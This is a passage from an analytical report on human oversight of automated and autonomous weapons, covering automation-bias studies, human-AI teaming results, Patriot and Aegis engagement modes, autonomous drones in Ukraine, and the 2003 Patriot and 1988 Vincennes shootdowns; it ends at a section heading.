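People can make the same error together even when the correct information is in front of them. Skitka repeated the cockpit experiment with 48 students working alone and 48 pairs. The participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions, and having a partner made no significant difference to either number. Both partners could see the gauges, which were accurate. However, the co-pilots also had to solve multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties, so the pairs did not have twice as much attention for the gauges. Reviewers in a busy targeting cell also have other work to do.

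### Teams of people and AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from medicine, image recognition and other fields. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. The losses came in tasks where people chose among fixed options, as they do when they approve or reject a target.

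The result depended on whether the people or the AI were better at the task. In one experiment, when the task was recognising birds in photographs, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%. When the task was spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine.

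The 2024 figures for Maven, 84% for human analysts and 60% for the algorithms, resemble those from the bird test, in which the person added most. As algorithms overtake analysts, a human check becomes more likely to lower overall accuracy. That alone would not be a reason to drop the check, because overall accuracy gives equal weight to a wrongful approval and a lost target. A check that rejects 50 valid targets to stop two wrongful strikes lowers accuracy, but a commander may still want it.

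Newer AI has not changed the average result. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, had AI agents collect and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, which produces text and images. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but 0.35 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Results were better where people and AI handled different parts of the task, as in the arrangement Cummings and Guerlain chose for the Tomahawk. However, the experiments varied greatly, and those that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

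The US Air Force has compared people and AI on military planning in a series of trials called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In the second trial, held in 2025, staff planned how a set of aircraft and weapons should strike a set of targets. They produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). Henley (2025), writing for the Air Force, reports that the machines generated 30 times as many options as teams without AI.

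Not all of the AI's plans would have worked. Major General Robert Claude said the errors were subtle, such as failing to choose the right sensor for the weather, and blamed the two weeks developers had to build the tools. An expert would need time to find such errors. If checking took one minute per plan, checking ten plans would use more than half of the time the AI had saved.

In the third trial, later that year, the best of six companies' tools did much better. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) reports that experts judged 97% of its plans viable, against 48% of those written by American, Canadian and British personnel, who took about 19 minutes. Colonel John Ohlund, who runs the programme, said the organisers had deliberately put the personnel under stress and given them problems outside their normal training.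 The company behind the best tool had also reformatted all the briefing data so its software could read them. Ohlund said none of the six tools was ready for operational use.

The published results of these trials compare plans written by people with plans written by AI, but they don't show how many of the AI's bad plans the personnel would have caught. With the best tool, a reviewer would have to find about three bad plans in a hundred, and the personnel in the trial wrote viable plans themselves only about half the time.

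## Systems that fire unless a person stops them, and systems that fire alone

In supervised engagement, the machine attacks unless someone stops it, so an inattentive supervisor lets all its mistakes through. Armed forces accept this risk mainly because some attackers arrive too quickly for a person to approve each shot.

### Patriot, Aegis and Phalanx

Patriot has two engagement modes. In semi-automatic mode, the system picks out and ranks threatening tracks, but fires only if an operator authorises each engagement. In automatic mode, it fires at any track that meets set parameters unless an operator halts it. As on Aegis, a separate setting determines whether the crew or the system identifies tracks.

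Aegis's Auto-Special setting follows the same rule as Patriot's automatic mode, but the US Army and Navy have used the two modes differently. When Patriot entered service, the guidance for crews was not to use automatic mode, according to Hawley. The Army's confidence in that mode grew after crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, and Army guidance from 2002 made it the default, as Kahn and colleagues report. Navy training favours human decisions. Several sailors on an Aegis ship help identify a track, and they can do so by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode.

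Phalanx is a radar-directed 20 mm cannon that many warships carry as a last defence against missiles. Its crew can leave it on standby or set it to auto-engage, which lets it find, track and fire at targets by itself. Early versions fired 3,000 rounds a minute, according to TWZ's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane*. At that rate, if a supervisor takes one second to react to a mistake, the gun has already fired 50 rounds.

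### Deciding before the target appears

People still make decisions in these systems, but earlier, when they set the criteria, the area and the mode. Suppose an officer tells a ship's system to fire at any track within 20 km that is heading for the ship at more than 300 m/s and has not answered an IFF query. This rule excludes an airliner flying at 250 m/s but covers a friendly fighter returning at 350 m/s with a broken transponder, and the officer may have set the rule before the fighter took off.

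An early decision can be better because the officer has time to ask for advice and check the rule against the previous day's air traffic. But the officer decides about a category of objects without seeing any of them, and the decision applies to everything that fits the category until someone changes the settings.

### How long a supervisor has

The veto window is the time a supervisor has to stop an engagement before it can no longer be undone. Its maximum length depends mostly on how far away the system first sees an object and how fast the object is moving. If *R* is the distance, *v* the speed, *t*<sub>c</sub> the time the system needs to classify the track and *t*<sub>i</sub> the time an interceptor needs to reach it, the longest possible window is:

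*R* / *v* − *t*<sub>c</sub> − *t*<sub>i</sub>

The table uses a distance of 25 km, which is roughly how far away a radar 20 metres above the sea can detect something flying just over the waves. It allows 10 seconds for classification and 15 for interception, both illustrative figures. The last column subtracts another 15 seconds, for a crew that wants time for a second shot if the first misses.

| Object | Speed | Arrives after | Window, one shot | Window, time for a second shot |
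|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast missile | 700 m/s | 36 s | 11 s | None (4 s too late) |
| Slower missile or airliner | 250 m/s | 100 s | 75 s | 60 s |
| Drone | 50 m/s | 500 s | 475 s | 460 s |

Against the fast missile, a person has 11 seconds to notice the alert, understand it and act, and no time at all if the ship is to have a second chance to stop the missile. Automatic fire is easy to justify in that case, but much harder against a lone drone, which the crew has almost eight minutes to examine. The middle row is the most dangerous for bystanders, because some anti-ship missiles fly at about the speed of an airliner, but the crew usually has at least a minute to work out whether the target is a missile or an airliner.

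These windows shrink when several objects arrive together. A supervisor judging 20 drones in 475 seconds has about 24 seconds for each, and one judging ten slower missiles in 75 seconds has less than eight. The windows also shrink when the radar detects an object late. A small drone first detected at 2 km arrives in 40 seconds, leaving the supervisor 15 seconds to judge it.

The software also limits how long a supervisor has to intervene. A system that fires as soon as it has classified a track gives the supervisor no time to stop the launch, even if the object is still minutes away. Cannon shells can't be recalled once fired, but Patriot's operators can abort a missile in flight, which may give them some time to intervene after launch.

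The arithmetic therefore supports a system that fires automatically at some kinds of target and waits for a person with others. Hawley's main complaint about Patriot is that its automatic mode was "mostly an all-or-none operating mode", with few points at which the crew could influence an engagement without taking over completely. By 2003, batteries had an automatic mode for ballistic missiles. But the same software classified the tracks, so one mislabelled as a ballistic missile could still trigger a launch, as happened that year.

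Hawley does not oppose automatic fire against large missile salvos, and he warns that crews who distrust the system may interfere so much that it can't keep up.

### Accidents with guns

On 25 February 1991, Iraq attacked the battleship USS Missouri off Kuwait before dawn, and an American gun hit the ship that afternoon. TWZ's *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* describes both events. During the Iraqi attack, the British destroyer HMS Gloucester shot down an Iraqi missile. Missouri's crew had switched their four Phalanx guns to auto-engage, but the guns did not fire.

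That afternoon, another British ship, HMS Exeter, saw smoke on the shore and warned that a missile was probably coming. The smoke came from an oil well that Iraqi troops had blown up. Missouri launched chaff, clouds of radar-reflecting material that draw missiles away from a ship, and the chaff fell between Missouri and the frigate USS Jarrett. Jarrett's Phalanx, already on auto-engage, locked on to the chaff and fired, and some of the rounds hit Missouri. The Navy later reported only "superficial damage".

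People made the first mistake by misinterpreting the smoke. The chaff then worked as designed, but it fooled an ally's radar. Testing the gun and the chaff separately might not have revealed the problem.

A Phalanx can also hit the wrong target after a human error. In 1996, a US Navy A-6 jet was towing a radar-reflecting banner for a Japanese destroyer's target practice. The destroyer's crew targeted the jet instead, and the gun shot it down in clear weather.

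A twin-barrelled Oerlikon 35 mm anti-aircraft gun killed nine soldiers during an exercise at Lohatla, South Africa, on 12 October 2007. *9 killed in army horror* (Hosken, Schmidt and du Plessis, 2007) described a "computerised" gun that swung wildly until it had emptied two 250-round magazines, while an officer risked her life trying to stop it. *Cannon runs amok, kills nine fleshies* (The Register, 2007) reported a software glitch as one early theory.

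Official accounts describe a much shorter event. According to Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007), the defence minister told parliament that eight guns stood 20 metres apart in a line facing north, and that technicians had just repaired the one that failed. The minister said a burst lasting an eighth of a second killed the nine and injured 15 others. Engelbrecht's *Software acquitted* (2008) reports that the gun swung 90 degrees to the left and fired eight shells in two seconds. That turn would have pointed it along the line of guns.

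A military board of inquiry and the police blamed a failure in the mechanism that turns the gun, and ruled out both software and negligence. A later inspection found broken spring pins in ten of the army's 48 guns of this type, which supports the mechanical explanation, according to Army Technology, which calls the cause a design flaw. Richard Young, a defence IT expert, disputed the finding on negligence. He told Engelbrecht that the end-stops, which keep the gun from turning outside a set arc, seemed to be missing. Both explanations could be right, since a pin could have broken and missing stops could have let the gun keep turning.

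The accident is better evidence about the limits of human intervention than about machine judgement. No supervisor could reliably have stopped the gun within two seconds, although by Young's account a set of metal stops would have. The accident is poor evidence about machine judgement because nothing in the official findings suggests that the gun selected a target.

### When automatic fire has been acceptable

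For decades, militaries have used systems that fire automatically, usually where the targets are plainly weapons, few friendly forces or civilians are nearby, the system fires by itself only for a short time, and a person can switch it off. Safeguard, which operated at the edge of space, came close to the ideal on the first two conditions, and few later systems have matched it.

An object can look like a weapon on radar without being one. The gun on USS Jarrett fired at a cloud of chaff, and a fast jet can have the speed and course of a missile. Drones make identification even harder when both sides fly similar models.

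The number of friendly ships and aircraft nearby changes during a war. Ships sail in groups, and aircraft return to base through the airspace that missile batteries defend. A crew that switched on automatic fire when most of what was in the sky was hostile may still have it on after the attackers have gone, when a "hostile" label is far less likely to be right.

Keeping the period of automatic fire short also gets harder as attacks get longer. A missile salvo may last minutes, but on 3 December 2026 Russia launched drones one after another at Ukrainian cities all day, according to President Zelenskyy. A defender who relies on automatic fire during such an attack has to leave it on for hours, when rescue helicopters and friendly aircraft may need to fly in the same area. Crews can also leave it on after an attack because they forget to switch it off or think the next attack is too close to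 risk doing so.

Hawley reports that the US military has long required "positive human control" over such systems without clearly defining it. In practice, he writes, the requirement could mean little more than "a warm body" at the control station. Supervisors who rarely operate the system by hand also get out of practice and take longer to understand what is happening when something goes wrong. The shortest windows in the table are therefore useful only to a supervisor who is already paying attention.

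### Harpy and Kargu-2

An operator cannot stop an unsupervised weapon once it is activated. Harpy's crew chooses a search area and launches the aircraft, which circles, listens for radar signals that match those in its memory, and dives on the source. The original version has no link through which an operator could call it off.

Harpy searches for air-defence radars, which are unusually easy to classify because they emit a distinctive signal and few civilian objects emit a similar one. The signal is weaker evidence of who owns the radar, especially when both sides bought theirs from the same country, and it gives no information about who is nearby. The crew has to judge both before launch, and the longer the aircraft flies, the more out of date that judgement may be.

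The Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter, became famous as possibly the first autonomous weapon to hunt people. In March 2021, a UN panel of experts on Libya reported that forces allied with the government in Tripoli had used drones and autonomous weapons, including the Kargu-2, against retreating troops in 2020. The panel described weapons programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. The manufacturer, STM, said that an operator must confirm each attack. The report is good evidence that the Kargu-2 was in Libya and had a claimed ability to attack alone, but it does not establish that one attacked anyone in that mode, or that one killed anybody.

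### Drones without an operator in Ukraine

The best-documented case is a Russian strike on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. The New York Times investigated it, and Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the investigation. A Molniya, a small fixed-wing drone, exploded near a petrol station and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Ukrainian investigators believe that its operators programmed it to fly to the station and that it was meant to choose its final target there by itself.

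Several pieces of evidence support the investigators. The drones they examined had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. The one that killed the three people flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. In the wreckage, investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, minicomputers that can run image recognition and cost a few hundred dollars. The module data was not encrypted, and the investigators said it included pictures of the terrain and code that showed which types of object, including propane tanks, the drone would recognise and attack.

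The missing antennas are strong evidence that nobody could stop the drones after launch. They don't prove that the drones selected targets, because a drone can also fly to fixed coordinates without a radio. The claim that they did depends on the code, and the published description of the code comes from one side in the war. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the modules were its own, but civilian robots use the same modules. Ukrainian officials showed reporters the wreckage of two similar drones, but the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the newspaper's article.

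Even if the investigators are right, a recognition error may not have caused the deaths. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that the drone failed to get around a building near the petrol station and exploded before reaching its target. Better recognition would not have prevented that crash, and people had sent the drone to the station.

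*Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that experts described these as the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. Ukraine may have done the same two years earlier, when, according to Toggweiler's *Ukraine*, a Ukrainian unit killed Russian soldiers and destroyed a truck with autonomous drones during a "test". By contrast, Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) says both sides had previously used AI only to hit targets an operator had chosen. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, has confirmed that Ukraine is testing drones in occupied Crimea that select their own targets. Meduza had found no reports of deaths from those tests by August.

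More recent claims concern Kyiv. Kryzhanivska (2026) writes in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that Russian forces struck the city on 2 December with drones that use autonomous guidance, and that some Russian designs can find, select and attack targets without an operator. Serhii Beskrestnov, a technology adviser to Ukraine's president, said that Ukrainian jamming had forced the drones to choose targets with their on-board systems (NV, *Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv chaotically*, 2026). He also said that drones knocked off target strike wherever they happen to be (Stanovych, *Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv now strike wherever they happen*, 2026).

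Beskrestnov gave more detail to the Financial Times, whose report a Ukrainian site summarises in *Росія дедалі частіше б’є по Києву дронами із виявленням цілей* (2026). Under the standard program, a jammed drone keeps looking for a target as long as it has fuel. Under another, it strikes anywhere. Only the first program selects a target, but in both cases nobody can call off the attack. If his account is right, an enemy's jamming can turn a drone under human control into an unsupervised weapon in mid-flight, which then does what its designers decided in advance.

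On 3 December, a jet-powered drone hit the roof of a shopping centre in Kyiv, killing at least four people, and another drone killed one person in a block of flats. These deaths fit Beskrestnov's warning, but it is unclear from the reports whether an operator, a navigation fault or an on-board program sent the drones into those buildings.

There is almost no data on how often such weapons select the wrong target. Neither Russia nor Ukraine has published how many drones it has launched in this mode, how many hit the intended kind of object, or how many hit something else. Evidence from wreckage is also skewed, because a drone that reaches its target usually destroys its own computer, so investigators learn most from drones that failed to explode.

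## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In the first two weeks of the 2003 Iraq war, US Patriot batteries shot down two allied jets, and an American jet attacked a Patriot radar. Three airmen died. The Army had sent the batteries to stop Iraqi ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005) task force that reviewed Patriot's performance in the war, the batteries had no assigned role against aircraft but could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles.

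### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. (Some accounts say 22 March, the date in Greenwich Mean Time.) It had just begun its descent when a Patriot missile hit it at about 18,000 feet, killing the pilot, Kevin Main, and the navigator, David Williams. The fullest public account is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the findings of the RAF Board of Inquiry.

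The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The software had classified the Tornado as one because its descent fitted the criteria and it had not answered an IFF query. The criteria were very broad because they drew on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The Board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. Iraq fired no anti-radiation weapons at coalition ground systems during the war, according to The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004).

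The Board found that the battery's interrogator for Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF, was working throughout. It concluded that the fault was in the Tornado, most likely a power failure. Ground crew had tested the jet's Mode 4 before engine start, but there is no firm evidence that the system answered any query during the mission. The cockpit display did not necessarily warn of such a failure, so the airmen did not know they should follow the procedures for flying without IFF.

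Coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted code, Mode 1, but the battery had not loaded the Mode 1 codes, which the Board counted as a contributory factor. Loading them might have made no difference, however, if a power failure had disabled the whole transponder.

The crew had few other ways to check. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and they could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The Board thought a crew with a wider picture of the airspace would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as a friendly jet with a broken transponder.

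The crew had about one minute to decide, according to the RAF Board, and their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the track as the jet's flight path changed. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) puts the decision time at less than ten seconds. Neither figure is easy to dismiss, because the Board had the jet's data recorder and witness statements, and Hawley's team read documents from the official inquiries. The two sources may have started counting from different moments. The crew could have watched the track develop in a minute, but ten seconds would barely have been enough to read the screen.

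Accounts also differ on how automatic the launch was. The Board lists "autonomous" operation among the causes, but uses the word to mean that the battery was cut off from headquarters. It says the crew launched the missile. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command also found that the crew fired in "perceived self-defense" and followed existing procedures. Hawley, however, traces both shootdowns to the Army's reliance on automatic mode, and the Defense Science Board calls the wartime operating protocol "largely automatic". None of these accounts states which mode this battery was in at launch.

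The Board's account, which is the most direct evidence, describes people accepting a recommendation. If the battery was instead in automatic mode, the crew's part was to let the launch go ahead. In both cases, the crew relied on a label they had little means of checking.

### An F-16 attacks a Patriot radar

On 24 March, a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf in Iraq. The F-16 fired an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar but hurt nobody, according to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. The crew in Kuwait had fired at the Tornado because they feared this kind of missile.

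The Defense Science Board writes that the attackers mistook the battery for an enemy missile system. The Air Force also called the attack accidental, but Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* quotes an F-16 pilot who complained that Patriots were "locking us up on a regular basis" and pointed out that they now had one fewer radar to do it with. His remark suggests that pilots had begun to see the batteries as a threat, which gives a pilot a reason to shoot early when a radar locks on, but it does not show that the attack was deliberate.

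### The F/A-18C and the launchers on standby

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted an additional check before any further launch. Hawley writes that batteries therefore put their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

On 2 April, a false ballistic-missile track appeared, which investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference with the radar. The tactical director, the officer in charge at the battalion's command post, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He wanted only to prepare for an engagement, but the batteries under him were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The shot killed Lieutenant Nathan White, who was flying a US Navy F/A-18C nearby.

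The effect of the director's order depended on a second setting:

| Mode for ballistic missiles | Launchers on standby | Launchers ready |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | Cannot fire | Waits for an operator to authorise the shot |
| Automatic | Cannot fire | Fires at a qualifying track unless an operator stops it |

With the launchers on standby, the batteries do not fire in either mode, so the two modes look the same from the outside. Hawley thinks the director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it in the heat of the moment. The safeguard thus failed because the person using it was not aware of the mode. It also meant that a routine order to prepare had the same effect as an order to fire.

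An operator could still have aborted the missile in flight. An Army board decided there was enough evidence at the time to abort it and recommended a reprimand for the director, but Hawley considers that judgement hindsight.

Central Command gave a different account, reported in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). In that account, one battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and notified the command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later, a second battery closer to the front also reported a missile and concluded that the missile was aimed at it. Each report made the others more convincing, and the centre ordered the launch of two missiles. Brookings, citing a 2019 study by the research organisation CNA, adds that the operator approved the system's recommendation "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him".

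If Central Command is right, people took their second look and still chose to fire, whereas Hawley's account means they never took it. The two versions could describe the same events, since an order to make launchers ready would look like a launch order to anyone who saw missiles leave immediately afterwards. Hawley explains the mechanism in more detail, while Central Command's summary does not explain why the operators were fooled. But Hawley published his explanation in 2017, 14 years after the shootdowns, and the lesson about the machine's state depends on it.

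The two versions also differ on what the radars detected. According to Central Command, it was a real jet with the wrong label, while in Hawley's version the radars were tracking nothing real. The PAC-3, the newer of the two Patriot missiles in use, has its own radar seeker and destroys its target by hitting it. In Hawley's version, the PAC-3 found no ballistic missile when it arrived, so it homed in on the F/A-18C.

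Theodore Postol, an MIT professor who had exposed Patriot's poor record in the 1991 Gulf War, offered a similar explanation in MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005). He suggested that batteries standing close together had picked up one another's radar signals, creating false targets that the system matched to real aircraft. He also thought the interceptors' homing was faulty, because they had changed course significantly to reach the jets, while a missile should search only a limited area. This was an outside critic's hypothesis, and the manufacturer, Raytheon, declined to be interviewed.

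Interference would also explain why agreement between the batteries was so misleading. Suppose the odds of a real missile are initially 1 to 100, and a battery is 20 times as likely to report a missile when one is present as when none is. One report raises the probability to about 17%, and a second, independent report raises it to 80%. If the same interference caused both reports, the second leaves the probability near 17%. Operators who treated the reports as independent would have been far too confident.

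### Hawley's explanation

In 2004, the Army's air-defence chief, Major General Michael Vane, asked Hawley's laboratory how the Army had got into this situation. He described an operator's day as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

Hawley's 2007 report starts with Patriot's design, years before the war. The designers automated functions and left the crew to handle whatever the system could not, without establishing whether people could do that job. Operational tests then showed that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks. Developers did not fully correct the problem, and the crews' training did not warn of it. Patriot's users kept believing that it would not mistake an aircraft for a missile, encouraged by its apparent success against Scuds in 1991.

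After 1991 the Army shortened crew training and staffed the Patriot batteries with less experienced people. Its board of inquiry criticised the training for emphasising "rote drills" over judgement, and considered the system too lethal for crews with so little training.

Patriot's all-or-none automatic mode made the problem worse. Commanders who wanted the system to track and calculate automatically but leave the decision to fire to a human had to improvise by disabling the launchers.

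Hawley had warned of such accidents in a 1992 working paper, so he had a reason to see them as proof that he was right. But an Army briefing from July 2003, before his investigation, identified one of the same weaknesses. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports the briefing's finding that control officers had trained mainly on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills needed to track everything else in the air had "atrophied".

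### The Defense Science Board and the MIT analysis

The Defense Science Board identified three shortfalls. The first was Mode 4 IFF, which "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises. The task force was puzzled that nobody had ever found the will to fix it. It reasoned that with 41,000 allied flights and about 60 Patriot units, the batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare failure could kill someone.

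The second shortfall was communication. Patriot, Aegis and airborne radar planes did not routinely combine their data, and a battery could be "very much alone". The third was an operating philosophy meant for heavy missile attacks, in which the system ran largely automatically and crews were trained to trust the software. The task force recommended more operator control and safe corridors for returning aircraft. It also cautioned that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes.

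McCarthy's MIT thesis, *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (2013), examined only the Tornado shootdown. It used a method developed by Nancy Leveson, McCarthy's supervisor, that treats safety as a matter of control. Each level of an organisation must impose limits on the level below and learn whether those limits are working. On this view, an accident can happen even if no single part breaks.

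McCarthy found inadequate controls at every level:

- The battery depended on a single source of identification, Mode 4.
- Battalion headquarters let it operate that way. Headquarters could have sent tighter missile criteria by voice for the crew to enter by hand, but did not.
- The RAF air wing tested only one IFF mode on the ground, and nobody caught the lack of replies in flight.
- The air command set approach speeds and heights without allowing for the position of Patriot batteries.
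- The land command did not give its batteries a complete picture of friendly air traffic.
- The combined headquarters did not make the air and land commands coordinate.

McCarthy worked mainly from the British summary and the Defense Science Board's report, so the thesis reinterprets their evidence rather than independently confirming it. Its contribution is to trace the crew's lack of information to particular decisions by other people. For example, the battery was deliberately allowed to operate without a data link because nearby troops needed protection from missiles.

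The Defense Science Board, Hawley and McCarthy agree that crews had learned to trust the system's labels and lacked the means to question them. The Board puts most emphasis on identification, Hawley on the work left to the operator, and McCarthy on coordination between commands.

The Tornado shootdown supports the Defense Science Board's emphasis on identification, since the RAF Board found that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the wrong label and the launch. Whether the F/A-18C shootdown also supports it depends on whose account is right. If the radars mislabelled a real jet, better identification might have saved it. If the track was false, no aircraft was at that position to answer a query, and the outcome depended on whether the operators would doubt the track and understand their own settings.

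CNA (2018) uses the F/A-18C shootdown as an example of fallible human judgement. It argues that people should exercise control throughout the targeting process, not only over the final trigger pull. The Tornado shootdown also fits this argument, because the best opportunities to prevent it came before the Patriot crew saw the symbol.

### The case for automatic fire

Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. The Defense Science Board judged eight of these engagements successful and the ninth probably so. None of the missiles caused damage or deaths. Even Hawley accepts that engaging ballistic missiles requires automation.

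Tighter control over firing can also put lives at risk. After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Hawley writes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get approval, so the rule effectively took Patriot out of the fight. No more ballistic missiles came, which he attributes to luck. If one had come with a chemical warhead, as the coalition feared, waiting for approval could have led to many more deaths than the two shootdowns did.

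This is a strong argument for automatic fire at ballistic missiles, but a weaker defence of shooting down the Tornado. The software had labelled that track an anti-radiation missile, and if the RAF Board's minute is right, the Patriot crew had time to wait for the label to change. But they believed the missile was heading for them, so waiting would have meant risking their lives.

### What changed, and what did not

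The Army replaced the improvised use of standby with a control called Weapon Safe, according to Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). When Weapon Safe is on, an operator must explicitly consent to each engagement. This removes the trap in the table, because making a launcher ready no longer amounts to consent.

The Army also installed satellite radios at battalion command posts and improved the software that classifies and matches tracks, according to the U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004). Instructors added scenarios like those of 2003 and began teaching crews to question the system's labels. The RAF's commander recommended a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure.

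Later Army guidance, which Brookings quotes, allows crews to engage aircraft and cruise missiles only in manual mode, but says they typically engage ballistic and anti-radiation missiles in automatic mode. The rule depends on correct classification, so a jet that the software mistook for an anti-radiation missile, as it did the Tornado, could still be engaged in automatic mode.

In 2006 the Army tested new Patriot software with a larger command post modelled on the control room of an Aegis ship. Hawley's team found that mistaken engagements of friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent" in the test.

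By 2017, Hawley thought the Army's most important improvement was accepting that Patriot could be wrong. But he wrote that training was still too short and that the Army moved people to other jobs before they became proficient. He also doubted that closer supervision would solve the problem, because people are poor at staying alert for a rare failure and then taking over within seconds. He reported that mistakes like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of new software, particularly when events departed from the script and crews faced a situation they had not trained for.

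## Shootdowns in which the crew made the decision

The Patriot crews of 2003 relied on labels that software had assigned. One remedy is to have people identify the target and order the shot themselves. As far as the public record shows, people did both in the cases below. Three of these shootdowns killed a total of 492 people.

### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, Iran, for Dubai. The cruiser USS Vincennes, which was fighting Iranian gunboats nearby, shot it down seven minutes later, killing all 290 people on board. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the Navy's inquiry. His report, *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air* (1988), compares the crew's testimony with tapes from the ship's Aegis system, which recorded sensor readings and most operators' button presses.

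| | Aegis tapes | Crew's reports and recollections |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude at launch | About 12,950 feet, climbing | Mostly 6,000 to 8,000 feet, descending |
| Speed at launch | About 385 knots | 445 to 450 knots |
| IFF replies | Mode III only, which civil and military aircraft both use | Mode II as well, with a code that Iranian F-14 fighters used |

The airliner climbed steadily until the missiles hit it. But in the last 20 to 30 seconds before the captain decided to fire, a petty officer repeatedly reported over the ship's internal circuit that it was descending. Several crew members later remembered a height of 7,800 feet. The airliner passed through that height 33 seconds after the first missile hit, as it fell toward the sea.

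Fogarty called in a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist, who suggested "scenario fulfilment", meaning that the petty officer was sure he was watching an attack and unconsciously made the data fit. Fogarty also offers a simpler explanation, that the petty officer may have read out only the range, which was falling, and his listeners may have taken it for altitude. The numbers were similar enough to confuse, since the aircraft was 12 nautical miles away at about 12,000 feet.

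The large screens in front of the captain could not show altitude, but a small readout at each console could, so anyone could have checked the reported descent there. The officer who advised the captain on air defence had a readout directly in front of him and did not check it. He testified that data "doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he had worked with and thought reliable. Three others supported the report of a descent, but it is unclear whether they reached that conclusion independently.

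### How the airliner became an F-14

An operator first labelled the track "unknown, assumed enemy", apparently under a standing instruction. About three minutes after take-off, the identification supervisor announced that the aircraft was sending the Mode II code of an F-14. He had selected the track as it left Bandar Abbas, an airport that military and civil aircraft share. He then left his IFF unit querying the area around the airport for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. Atmospheric conditions carried radio signals unusually far that day, so a military aircraft on the ground could have answered. The reply was probably a genuine one from another aircraft.

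Aegis's main IFF records, which tied each reply to a track, contained only Mode III replies. The crew therefore had two conflicting displays and believed the wrong one. The supervisor also checked the airline timetable, but the flight had left 27 minutes late.

The crew had reasons to expect an attack. Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and intelligence reports warned of an attack around the 4 July weekend. An Iraqi jet had attacked the USS Stark the year before. One of their own ship's guns had jammed, and the ship was turning so sharply to aim the other that books and equipment fell off the desks.

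Their recent experience may have misled them too. In the previous month, US ships in the Gulf had issued 150 radio challenges, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. These figures exclude airliners that nobody needed to challenge, and more than 1,000 commercial flights crossed the Gulf each week. Ten were due to leave Bandar Abbas that day.

The Vincennes crew warned the aircraft repeatedly and got no reply. Fogarty thought the pilot was probably too busy climbing to monitor the international distress frequency, and that the warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were for. At one point the crew addressed an "Iranian F-14" on the military frequency.

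One officer stood up and called out that the track might be a commercial aircraft. The captain raised his hand to acknowledge him, but the track was still labeled an F-14.

### Did Aegis identify an airliner?

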